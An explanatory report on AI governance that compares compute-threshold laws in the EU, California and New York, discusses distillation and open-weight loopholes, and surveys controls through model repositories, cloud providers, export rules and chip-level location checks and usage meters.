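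DeepSeek adopted formal rules on 3 December 2026. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports that they can restrict the publication of weights. A fuller account comes from the Chinese business news service Yicai, where 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, explains that DeepSeek will judge publishing weights separately from offering a model through its website or programming interface. It will test every model it plans to publish without the filters on its servers. The tests cover hacking, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. In each area, the model falls into one of three levels:

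| Level | Ability in that area | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The model passes the safety evaluation |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the best hosted models | Further risk analysis, strict safeguards and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At least equal to the best hosted models | As for L2, with evidence that the remaining risk is well short of DeepSeek's limit |

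The boundary between L1 and L2 rises whenever anyone, including DeepSeek, publishes a stronger open-weight model, so a model that needs committee approval this year might not need it next year. The limit on remaining risk matters more than this boundary, provided DeepSeek keeps the limit fixed. The ethics committee has at least seven members, all from the company's departments, and invites outside experts when it sees a need. Liu doubts whether AI companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

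## Laws that attach to training compute

DeepSeek's voluntary release policy classifies models by what they can do, whereas binding laws in the European Union, California and New York classify them mainly by the number of operations used to train them. The 32-billion-parameter example model was trained with too few operations to trigger the strictest duties in any of the three, although anyone can download a model like it and nobody can withdraw it.

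### Why regulators chose compute

Regulators want to know how dangerous a model is, but nobody can measure that until the model exists. A developer knows the training compute, or number of operations, of a large run roughly before it begins, because it has to arrange thousands of chips. Larger runs have also tended to produce more capable models.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives four reasons why compute is easier to govern than data, algorithms or finished models. Compute is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and its supply chain is concentrated. These reasons are meant for large clusters of chips, and most of them do not apply to a laptop.

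Large clusters are hard to hide. A server with eight H100s draws about 10 kilowatts, so the 4,000 chips that could train the example model in 50 days would need about 5 megawatts, before cooling. Clusters used for the largest models need far more power, as well as building permits and power connections, and are often visible in satellite images. A gaming card draws 600 watts, less than a kettle, and nobody outside the house can tell from its power use whether it is running a game or a language model.

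Excludability means that whoever holds a chip can refuse to let others use it. For example, a cloud company can cut off a customer halfway through a training run. Nobody can withhold an idea this way once it is public. Sastry and colleagues cite the American government's failed attempts in the 1970s to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm. On a laptop, the user holds the chip, so no separate holder can refuse access.

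Compute is quantifiable because an inspector can multiply the number of chips by their speed and the time they ran:

- 4,000 chips × 4 × 10^14 FLOP a second × 4.3 million seconds ≈ 6.9 × 10^24 FLOP

That is enough to check a developer's declared figure against the cluster's records. An inspector could measure a laptop's work in the same way but would learn little, because an hour of output from the example model takes about 2.5 × 10^16 FLOP whether the model is writing a novel or a thousand fraudulent emails.

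The chips in large clusters and personal computers both come from a concentrated supply chain. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips, including the processors in Apple's laptops and NVIDIA's gaming cards, with equipment that only the Dutch company ASML builds. But a government can track chips to the few companies that build large clusters much more easily than to everyone who owns a laptop.

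Sastry and colleagues accept these limits. They recommend excluding small-scale computing from any controls, partly to protect privacy. They also argue that governments should regulate the development of models, because a single copy takes so little compute to run that the authorities can't find every computer running one. This makes training the last stage a regulator can expect to observe.

### The European rules

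The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". Article 51 presumes that a model poses this risk once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will. It can argue that its model is an exception. Unless the Commission agrees, the developer must test the model, including with deliberate attacks, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

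The Act doesn't give a compute figure for the lower tier, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for providers* (2025) do. Under the guidelines, a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, images or video. A model trained only to transcribe speech is too narrow to count, even if its training used that much compute, as PYMNTS explains. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27*. Developers in this tier must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

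The lower tier covers some very small models. Alibaba's smallest Qwen3 model has 0.6 billion parameters and runs on almost any phone. If it was trained on the same 36 trillion tokens as the larger ones, its training took about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. The Stack reported that Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above the 10^23 level and 126 more that might be above it.

At 6.9 × 10^24 FLOP, the example model is far above the lower level and at 69% of the upper one. A stricter count would still put it between the two. Including the compute used to compare tokens with earlier ones brings the total to 7.4 × 10^24 FLOP. The Act also counts the compute used to generate synthetic training data. If a 72-billion-parameter model had generated 5 trillion tokens of the training text, that would add 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, for a total of about 8.1 × 10^24.

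However, a model that runs on a gaming card can still exceed the threshold. The example model would have crossed 10^25 FLOP if its developer had trained it on 52 trillion tokens instead of 36 trillion, at a cost of about $19 million, and its file would have been the same size.

### The open-source exemption

A developer that releases a general-purpose model under a free and open-source licence doesn't have to write the technical documentation or provide information to companies that build on the model. To qualify, the licence must let people access, use, modify and distribute the model, and the developer must publish the weights and information about the architecture and use. The reasoning is that publication already provides much of the same transparency. The developer still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data.

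The developer loses the exemption if it makes money from access to the model. PPC Land reports that this includes charging for commercial use under a second licence, and collecting users' personal data as a condition of access unless the data are used only for security. The exemption also doesn't apply to models with systemic risk.

Qwen3-32B, released under the Apache 2.0 licence, should qualify for the exemption. Kimi K3 probably doesn't, because Moonshot requires large sellers to sign a separate agreement. K3 would lose the exemption anyway if its training took the 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP estimated earlier.

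Under the exemption, a developer that publishes a capable model trained with just under 10^25 FLOP has fewer duties than one that keeps a similar model on its own servers, although only the second can withdraw its model or watch for misuse. The exemption itself does little to reduce public protection, because the duties it removes concern paperwork rather than safety. But below 10^25 FLOP, neither developer has to assess the model's systemic risks unless the Commission decides otherwise.

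### The Commission's powers

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and information from a developer, and evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. For an evaluation, it can require access to the model through a programming interface or to the source code. It can also require a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to make models released before August 2025, such as Qwen3-32B, comply.

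The Commission can download an open-weight model like anyone else, so for these models its new powers are mainly useful for obtaining training data and internal test results. An order to recall such a model would affect only the official download.

All these duties fall on providers, the companies that put models on the European market. A person who runs a model at home for private purposes is neither a provider nor a "deployer", the Act's term for someone who uses an AI system professionally. *AI Goes Off the Grid* is therefore right that the Act's rules depend on an identifiable company, but that company can still be liable for what it did before users downloaded the model.

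### When a modifier becomes a provider

Someone who fine-tunes another developer's model might also count as a provider, but only if the modification uses more than one-third of the compute that trained the original model, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) calls this threshold an "indicative criterion" and notes that it applies only to downstream modifiers. If the original developer modifies its own model, it still counts as the same model.

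For the example model, one-third is 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which costs about $4.4 million at $2.74 per GPU-hour. The 800,000-answer distillation estimated earlier takes 7.7 × 10^20 FLOP, about 3,000 times less.

A modifier who can't find or estimate the original model's training compute uses a third of the threshold for the model's tier instead. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* gives this as a third of 10^23 FLOP for ordinary general-purpose models and a third of 10^25 FLOP for those with systemic risk. The lower amount is 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, or about $63,000 of computing. That is 43 times the compute used for the distillation, so the distillation still doesn't count.

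A modifier who exceeds the threshold only has to document the modification and the data used for it, unless the model poses systemic risk, in which case all the systemic-risk duties apply. The Commission set the threshold high to spare the many businesses that adapt models for ordinary uses.

Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, had proposed a stricter line for American law, at 15% of the original compute. They worked from a formula in which a model's prediction error falls slowly as compute grows:

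- error ∝ compute^−0.15

They reasoned that a 2% improvement would be too large to be due to chance, and under this formula it takes 14.4% more compute. The Commission's one-third corresponds to an improvement of about 4%.

Under both figures, fine-tuning counts as more of the original training, but a small amount of well-chosen text can change a model far more than the same amount of original training would, as the R1 distillations and the tampering tests showed. A rule based on compute will identify a company that is really building a new model, but it is a poor measure of how dangerous a modification is.

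### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A developer must publish a report on each model before releasing it and tell the state about serious safety incidents, usually within 15 days. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

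New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after she and the legislature agreed on amendments that brought it close to California's law. It requires incident reports within 72 hours and sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

| Rule | Training compute | Main other condition | Example model |
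|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose | Over 10^23 FLOP | Generates language, images or video | Covered, at 69 times the level |
| EU, systemic risk | Over 10^25 FLOP | None, and the Commission can add smaller models | Not presumed to qualify, at 69% of the level |
| California, SB 53 | Over 10^26 operations | Revenue over $500 million for the heaviest duties | Not covered, at 7% of the level |
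| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Over 10^26 operations | Revenue over $500 million for the main duties | Not covered, at 7% of the level |

The example model would need about 520 trillion tokens of training text to reach the American threshold. Even Kimi K3 used only an estimated 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP, less than a quarter of the threshold. The two state laws therefore appear to cover none of the models that people run at home, and may not cover the largest open-weight model either.

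California's earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would also have covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million. In his veto message, Newsom questioned whether the law should depend on a model's cost and compute or on its actual risks. SB 53, which he signed a year later, still uses compute but requires much less of developers.

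### Counting the teacher's compute

A student model benefits from the compute used to train its teacher, so whether a law covers the student can depend on how it counts that compute. According to Recital 111 of the EU's AI Act, cumulative compute includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. The recital doesn't mention the compute used to train the model that generated the data, and Pistillo and Villalobos conclude from this that the Act doesn't address this kind of reuse.

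DeepSeek's R1 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, so writing 4 billion tokens of answers takes about 3 × 10^20 FLOP. Training R1's base model on DeepSeek's reported 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly 11,000 times as much. If the law counted only the answers, the example model distilled from R1 would stay at 6.9 × 10^24 FLOP, but also counting all of R1's training would bring the total to 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP, just over the systemic-risk threshold.

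Counting all of it would be hard to defend, though, because a researcher who spent a few dollars training the example on a thousand of R1's answers would then have pushed it over the threshold. A developer whose web data happened to contain some of R1's output might have done the same.

The compute threshold in California's law covers the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes. The law has no rule on synthetic data or teacher models. A user who fine-tunes another developer's frontier model doesn't take on that developer's duties, because the law applies only to those who have used, or plan to use, enough compute themselves to cross the threshold.

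New York's legislature originally passed a clause that treated a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model too, if the distilled model's own compute cost more than $5 million. The amended act follows California's definition and appears to have dropped the clause. The clause would not have covered the distillations described earlier, which cost less than $1,500 in compute. It could have covered a model like the example if a large developer had spent $13 million training it from scratch on a frontier model's output.

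### The case that thresholds miss local models

Critics of compute thresholds argue roughly as follows:

1. Threshold laws place their safety duties on developers whose models took more than a fixed amount of compute to train.
2. A developer can give a smaller model the abilities of a larger one while using little of the compute that the laws count.
3. A model below the threshold may therefore be able to do serious harm.
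4. If people can download it and run it at home, nobody else can reliably monitor or stop its use.
5. Therefore, threshold laws impose no safety duties on some of the models that are hardest to control.

Hooker's *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) supplies much of the evidence for the second premise. She attributes much recent progress to better data and training methods, and gives examples of small models that easily outperform far larger ones, such as Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, which outperforms Falcon with 180 billion.

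Hooker's comparison exaggerates the difference between the models because it uses parameter counts, whereas the laws use FLOP. Falcon has over 22 times as many parameters as Llama 3, but Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon's developers used 3.5 trillion. That works out at 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP for Llama 3 and 3.8 × 10^24 for Falcon. Llama 3 therefore outperformed Falcon with about a fifth of the compute, which still supports Hooker's point, but less strongly.

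In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026) collected test results for over 5,000 open models from Hugging Face. He found that the model size needed to average 35% on six tests had fallen about tenfold in a year. He warns that some developers may have tuned their models to the tests. His figures also measure size rather than training compute, and developers now train small models on far more text than before.

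Distillation supports the second premise more directly. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that it can cut the compute needed for a given ability by up to a factor of ten. They also describe how a company could exploit this by training a teacher model above the threshold, never releasing it, and selling only a student model that falls below. Whether this worked would depend on how closely regulators checked for unreleased models.

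A model can also gain ability after training if the user lets it work longer on each problem. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that 100 to 1,000 times more inference compute can replace about 100 times more training compute. If so, the example model could match one trained with about 7 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above every threshold in the table. A home user could run the extra inference, since a gaming card can make a hundred attempts at a problem in about 40 minutes. But the estimate is rough, and it is more believable for programming, where software can check each attempt, than for a task where a person has to pick the best of several hundred answers.

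Puri estimated the computing needed to produce the material used in past cases of disinformation, fraud, voice cloning and faked images with models below 30 billion parameters. Ten older data-centre chips, which together cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, would have been enough for every campaign. One case involved up to 100,000 social media posts about Brexit. At 50 tokens per post, Puri's example model could write that many on one gaming card in about 13 hours.

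This shows that computing power wouldn't limit such campaigns, but not that they would succeed. Puri concedes that nobody has fully proved models of this size are good enough, though he cites an experiment in which models with as few as 7 billion parameters were more politically persuasive than a human control group. Most of the harms he studied also differ from those the laws address. A scam that costs a company a few million dollars falls far short of California's definition of a catastrophe, so SB 53 wouldn't require a developer to plan for it even if the model were above the threshold. Puri's evidence is strongest for ordinary crime, while the argument about catastrophic harm depends on whether small models acquire the relevant knowledge of biology or skill at hacking.

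### The case for keeping thresholds

Defenders of thresholds agree that compute is an imperfect measure. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, call thresholds one tool among many and want tests of a model's abilities to supplement them. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, likewise considers them useful for choosing which models to examine but insufficient as regulation on their own. On this view, a threshold only determines which developers must look closely for danger, and a model below it isn't necessarily safe.

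Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that new dangers will probably appear first in the models trained with the most compute. If so, testing those models also gives warning about models that run on local hardware, which have reached the same benchmark scores roughly six to twelve months later. A regulator who learns that a large model can help with a dangerous task has about that long to prepare, for instance by getting software companies to fix flaws. This is a good reason to test large models, but testing them imposes no duties on a developer who later publishes a small model with the same ability.

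Defenders can also reply that a capable student model needs a capable teacher model, and that the law covers the teacher. The law does cover the most advanced closed models, whose developers must assess their risks and protect their weights. However, the teacher's developer may not know who is training on its answers, and the student's developer can be a different company in another country. Some good teachers also fall below the threshold, such as R1, which took about a third of 10^25 FLOP by the estimate above.

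That weakens Pistillo and Villalobos's proposal to cover every student whose teacher exceeds the threshold, because the rule would have missed R1's students. They also suggest lowering the threshold tenfold whenever a developer uses distillation. In Europe, the resulting threshold of 10^24 FLOP would cover the example model after any distillation, even a researcher's run on a thousand answers, unless the law also exempted small modifications.

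Lowering the threshold for everyone enough to stop the harmful campaigns would also stop legitimate work. Puri measured the computing used for ordinary jobs such as predicting protein structures, transcribing customer calls and detecting spam, and every one needed more than any of the campaigns.

Fixed thresholds also cover more large models every year. In late 2024, about 20 models exceeded 10^25 FLOP. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 165 will do so by the end of 2028, and that 81 will exceed 10^26. Regulators may then struggle to supervise them all. Hooker proposes adjusting the threshold each year to cover a set percentage of new models, and adding an index that combines several measures of risk. The moving threshold would ease the regulators' workload, but it would rise with the largest models and leave local ones further below it, so only the index could cover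 local models.

Heim and Koessler see promise in another measure, effective compute, which adjusts for improvements in training methods. Suppose better methods reduce the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year. The example's 6.9 × 10^24 FLOP in 2025 would then be equivalent to 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP with 2024 methods, which exceeds the threshold the EU adopted that year. But regulators would have to estimate the rate of improvement, which would lose some of the simplicity that made compute attractive.

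The EU AI Act can cover dangerous models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* notes that the Act also allows regulators to use benchmarks and other indicators, so training a small student model may not be enough to avoid the systemic-risk duties. The European Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The California and New York laws have no equivalent, so they don't cover a model trained with less than 10^26 operations, however capable it is.

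The Commission's criteria for designating a model include its size, training data, abilities and reach. Reach is harder to establish for a local model than for a hosted one. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the European market once it is available to 10,000 registered business users in the EU, but people can run a downloaded model without registering. To designate a local model, the Commission would probably have to rely on tests of its abilities. If the designation came after the weights were public, the developer would have to assess and reduce the risks of copies it no longer controls.

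## Control through distributors, hosts, chips and criminal law

When the European Commission issues an order about a model whose weights are already public, the order binds the developer, who no longer controls the copies. A state can also act on the websites that store weights, the cloud companies that run the larger models, the companies that make and export chips, and users.

| Point of control | What a state can do | Whom it reaches | Whom it misses |
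|---|---|---|---|
| Model repositories | Order a model's removal | People who look for models on well-known sites | Anyone with a copy or a link to a mirror |
| App stores | Order an app's removal | Most phone users | People who load weights themselves |
| Cloud companies | Require identity checks, records and refusals | Customers who rent many chips | Owners of hardware, and small customers |
| Exporters | Require licences | Companies that send chips or unpublished weights abroad | Anyone who downloads published weights |
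| Chip makers | Require location checks or usage limits | Buyers of new data-centre chips | Owners of phones, laptops and older cards |
| Users | Punish possession or use | People whom the police identify | People who share nothing and attract no attention |

### Model repositories

Most people who want an open-weight model go to Hugging Face, which Özcan and colleagues say hosts more than 200,000 text-generation models. The company holds the files, so it can stop downloads without the developer's consent. In June 2022 it blocked access to GPT-4chan, a model that a YouTuber had trained on millions of posts from 4chan's politics board, where racist abuse is common. People had already downloaded the model more than a thousand times, and copies stayed in circulation.

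Hugging Face made that decision itself, but a government can also put pressure on a repository. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a site that stores other people's files can become liable for illegal ones if it learns about them and leaves them up. This applies to a model only if another law makes the model illegal, and few laws do.

Private companies can also get models removed from hosting sites. In May 2025, after pressure from payment companies, the image-model sharing site Civitai removed models made to imitate real people. In July, the news site 404 Media reported that users had moved more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face.

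### Whether banned weights would become marginal

Supporters of a ban on certain weights don't need to claim that every copy would disappear. They can argue as follows:

1. Most people get models from a few large sites, or inside finished apps.
2. If a model became illegal, those sites and app makers would drop it.
3. Businesses would avoid it for fear of fines, and volunteers would stop adapting their software to run it.
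4. A legal model would do almost everything an ordinary user wants.
5. Therefore, few ordinary users would keep using the banned one.

Research on online piracy gives this some support. In *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (2020), Danaher and colleagues studied British court orders that made internet providers block pirate sites. When the providers blocked only The Pirate Bay in 2012, users mostly moved to other pirate sites. When they blocked 19 sites in 2013, visits to legal subscription services rose. None of the blocks was hard to get around, but together they were enough of a nuisance that some users gave up.

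The main objection is that mirrors and foreign hosts would replace the sites that complied. A mirror is a copy of a file on another site. If people post copies at random times and the authorities take each one down after a while, the average number online is:

- mirrors online = new copies per day × days each one stays up

If one new copy of a model appears online each day and each takes a week to remove, seven are online on average, and the chance of finding none at a given moment is e^−7, or about 0.1%. If the authorities removed each copy within a day, that chance would rise to 37%. They would have to remove copies much faster still to make the model hard to find, and people could still share it privately.

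Foreign hosts are a bigger problem for the ban, because a takedown order may not bind them. The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* notes that companies can download the leading Chinese models and host them anywhere in the world. Alibaba runs its own repository, ModelScope, from China. A host abroad can also run the banned model and sell access through a website, so people without suitable hardware could use it too.

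How well a ban works therefore depends mostly on the fourth premise. That premise is plausible for a general model used to write letters or code, since there are many others. It fails when people want a model because it does what the legal ones won't do. Civitai's users saved thousands of models because they had no approved substitute.

### App stores

App stores have more power over phones than repositories do, because most people install phone apps only from Apple's or Google's store. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority asked DeepSeek what it did with Italians' personal data. The next day, DeepSeek's app disappeared from both companies' Italian stores. The authority then ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data.

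The weights of DeepSeek's R1 stayed on Hugging Face, where Italians could still download them. This hardly mattered to the authority, which was worried about conversations going to servers in China, because a local copy doesn't send them there. If the authority had been worried about what the model could do, removing the app would have achieved much less.

An app store also can't easily block one model if an app can load any weights file. It would have to ban the whole app or make its developer check each file against a list, and a slightly altered copy would evade that check. Laptop owners can usually install software without going through a store.

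### Cloud companies

Someone who wants to run Kimi K3 will probably have to rent the hardware. Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, cites a proposal for cloud companies to act as record-keepers, verifiers and enforcers for governments.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that cloud companies already record for billing which chips a customer uses, for how long, and how much power and network capacity they take. Researchers have used such measurements to recognise AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model, without reading the customer's data. But they tested this on customers who weren't trying to hide their activity, and nobody has systematically measured how well it works on those who are.

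A government can also require "know your customer" checks like those at banks. In one version Ansari describes, the cloud company verifies the customer's identity, counts their chip-hours and raises a warning when the count reaches set fractions of a legal threshold. A customer can avoid the warning by splitting the work between cloud companies.

Hosts can identify customers who train large models by counting the GPU-hours they use. A training run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million GPU-hours on H100s, so a warning set at 1% of that would trigger after 690,000 GPU-hours. Distilling the 32-billion-parameter example model on 800,000 answers takes only 533 GPU-hours, about 1,300 times fewer than the warning threshold. A customer who only runs the model needs a single chip and looks like thousands of other small customers.

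The United States now applies such checks to companies with headquarters or parents in China and certain other countries. Under its November 2026 rule, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre that provides these companies with more computing power than about 750 H100s. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the supplier must find out how the data centre checks its customers. If the data centre can't or won't explain, the rule presumes that the supplier knew about the forbidden use. The rule counts chips at linked sites together, so the operator can't avoid the limit by spreading them out.

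The limit leaves plenty of room for running models. K3 needs 24 H100s, so a Chinese company could run about 31 copies on 750 of them. The rule also depends on who the customer is rather than which model they run, so a French customer could rent the same servers to run K3 without restriction.

The Commerce Department may have to defend its authority over remote access in court, because it used to treat cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the department had also supported a bill to extend its powers to remote access, apparently because it thought it needed new legislation.

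Enforcement also takes time. Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore and a major NVIDIA customer, has been accused of helping to provide restricted chips to China. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the US Commerce Department investigated Megaspeed for months before the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025. Commerce added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies to its Entity List on 23 November 2026.

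### Why export controls leave out published weights

American export rules generally don't apply to technology or software that its owner has published. The rule of January 2025 on model weights kept this exception. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* describes its scope. It covered weights from models trained with at least 10^26 operations, but not:

- published weights
- closed weights made by further training a published model, if the extra training took no more than 10^25 operations or 10% of the total, whichever was higher
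- closed weights from a model trained with fewer operations than the most powerful published one

Under the last exclusion, each larger open release would have freed some closed models from export control. If a developer had published a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, no closed model trained with fewer operations would have needed an export licence. The exclusion makes sense if the aim is to keep foreign rivals from getting something they don't already have, but less sense if the aim is to keep a dangerous ability rare.

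Commerce said it left out published weights because the economic and social benefits of publishing them outweighed the risks at the time. There was also a practical reason, since a licence requirement can't separate foreign readers from American ones once a file is on a public website. Just Security argues that attempts to control open models would be "porous and ineffective" and could disrupt innovation. It links the exclusion to the backlash against SB 1047, the Californian bill that Governor Newsom vetoed. A ban on publication would also face constitutional objections in the United States.

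The American government has tried to use export law to restrict published files before. In May 2013 the State Department told Defense Distributed, a group in Texas, to take down its plans for a 3D-printed pistol, saying the plans might need an export licence. The group complied, but people had already downloaded the plans about 100,000 times in two days, and other sites kept copies online.

International rules don't fill the gap. SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, finds it open to interpretation whether countries' shared standards for export controls apply to AI models. If a country restricts its own developers, users may just switch to models from another country. Lawfare reports that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the American order against Anthropic in June, and advertised it as a model that any company could download and run regardless of borders. A day later, the city government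 of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen.

Holland & Knight confirms that the November 2026 rule formally removed the January 2025 rule, including its control on model weights, which Commerce had already stopped enforcing. The United States therefore has no general export control on model weights, open or closed, though it can still write to a single company, as it did to Anthropic.

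Once weights are public, export controls can work only at what Khawam calls chokepoints. A government can still require a licence to sell advanced chips, rent out large numbers of them, or transfer weights that a developer hasn't published. These licences can slow the development of the next model or limit how widely someone runs the current one, but they don't affect a copy on a gaming graphics card.

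### China's draft controls

Many leading open-weight models come from China, so Chinese export law may matter more to their future than American law. On 16 October 2026, two Chinese ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of which concern AI, to the country's export-control list. Shivam's *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* lists the thresholds for models, of which a model needs to meet only one. They include 10^26 FLOP of training compute, two trillion parameters, and a place among the world's top ten on relevant rankings.

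Kimi K3 would qualify by size, with 2.8 trillion parameters, although its estimated training compute is less than a quarter of the limit. The example model is far below both figures, so it would be covered only if it ranked among the top ten or met another criterion, such as training on data that Chinese law classes as important.

The Indian Express' *China's AI export order is a switch, not a wall* reports that under the draft order, open-weight models already in wide use would get "automatic licensing", so developers would need a licence but could expect quick approval. The writer argues that this leaves exporters free for now but gives Beijing a way to stop them later. The ministries left hosted services out of the draft, so a foreign customer could keep sending prompts to a model in China even if its developer could no longer publish the weights. Washington did nearly the reverse in June,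 when it restricted access to Anthropic's hosted models but left published weights uncontrolled.

The ministries took comments on the list until 15 November. A temporary duty to register exports of these technologies took effect immediately. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) found no precedent for this duty in earlier revisions of the list, and suggests that Beijing wants better data before it decides what to license. As with the American rules, a refused licence could stop a future release but wouldn't affect Qwen3-32B or any other model that people abroad already have.

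### Location checks, usage limits and attestation

A smuggled chip runs a published model as well as a legal one does, which is one reason American lawmakers want chips to report where they are. A location check can use the time a message takes to travel. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so:

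- greatest possible distance = 200,000 km/s × round-trip time ÷ 2

If a chip responds to a server in Singapore within 2 milliseconds, it is no more than 200 kilometres away. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, would need at least 26 milliseconds. Its owner can delay the response to make the chip seem farther away but can't make it seem nearer. This location check fails if someone copies the secret key out of the chip. If a chip stays offline, the check can show only that it has stopped responding.

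Lau and colleagues report that NVIDIA now requires some overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are. The Chip Security Act would make such checks compulsory. As introduced in May 2025, it gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on advanced chips for export, and it obliged exporters to report chips found in the wrong place. It was not law at the start of December 2026, when lawmakers were circulating text from it and from the AI OVERWATCH Act for possible inclusion in the annual defence bill. The updated AI OVERWATCH Act would permanently bar China from buying the most advanced chips or using them remotely. The House's Republican Speaker and Democratic leader both supported adding chip restrictions to the final defence bill.

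A usage limit stops a chip after a certain amount of work. Ansari describes a design with thousands of small security blocks spread across the chip. Each holds an allowance that shrinks as the chip computes, and the chip needs a new licence when the allowance runs out. A block takes fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use at most 400 million of the H100's 80 billion, or 0.5%. Another design puts a separate guard processor in a tamper-proof case, which is easier to protect but has to inspect everything that goes in and out of the chip. The cheapest option adapts the counters that chips already contain for finding faults. Ansari considers it the weakest, because an owner can reach those counters through the chip's control software.

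Nobody has published a working prototype of a secure meter. One estimate he cites is that development would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have the meter. If work began now, that would happen between 2032 and 2034.

A meter designed to measure training would not register a home user. Running the example model nonstop on a gaming card for a year takes about 2.2 × 10^20 FLOP, so the card would need about 45,000 years to reach 10^25 FLOP.

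Attestation is a signed report of the software a chip is running, which lets developers send sealed weights to customers. A regulator could use the same report to check that a data centre was running an approved model with its filters in place. The report would not show what customers use the model for. Someone also has to require the report, and a person who runs a model at home has no reason to request one from their own graphics card.

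### Why the proposals leave out consumer hardware

Data-centre chips are expensive and usually connected to a network, and manufacturers sell most of them in large orders to companies they know. By contrast, manufacturers ship tens of millions of graphics cards and more than a billion phones a year through shops, and buyers may resell them or never connect them to the internet. A rule for new products would also miss every card already in use, and those cards can run models released years later.

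Some gaming cards fall under export rules because of their speed. In 2023 the United States restricted sales of the RTX 4090 to China, and NVIDIA made a slower version for that market. The restriction affects who can buy the card but doesn't limit what an owner does with it.

In February 2021, during a shortage, NVIDIA released a consumer graphics card, the RTX 3060, with a limiter that roughly halved its speed at mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum, so that more cards would go to gamers. The next month, NVIDIA accidentally published software that removed the limit. Later cards had a stronger limiter, which outsiders had defeated by May 2022.

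A limit on AI would be harder to design than the limit on mining. Mining repeats one recognisable calculation that games don't need. Language models mostly multiply matrices, but so do the small neural networks that many games use to sharpen the picture. A card that blocked this work would be worse at running games, its main purpose. Even the mining limit, which had the manufacturer's full support, lasted little more than a year.

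### Ansari's ratings of what is feasible

Ansari has published two surveys of such controls, each covering 20 mechanisms. The April survey deals with chips and data centres, and the September survey with running models. In both, Ansari sorts the mechanisms into monitoring, verification and enforcement, and rates each on a four-point scale.

| Rating | Hardware survey | Inference survey |
|---|---|---|
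| Currently deployable | Working prototypes or products exist | A major provider uses the underlying technology |
| Near-term | Needs engineering but no basic research | About 2 to 3 years away |
| Requires R&D | Plausible, with no working prototype | About 5 to 10 years away |
| Speculative | A concept only | A concept only |

Where sources disagreed about a mechanism, he chose the more cautious rating. For the September survey, a second person rated seven of the 20 mechanisms independently and agreed exactly on five. The usual measure of agreement, Cohen's kappa, corrects for luck:

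- kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

It comes to 0.53, which implies that chance would have produced about 39% agreement. Ansari's main figure is 0.74, from a version that penalises near misses less, and both disagreements were by one point. With only seven mechanisms, one more disagreement would have changed either figure a lot, and he warns against relying on the exact number.

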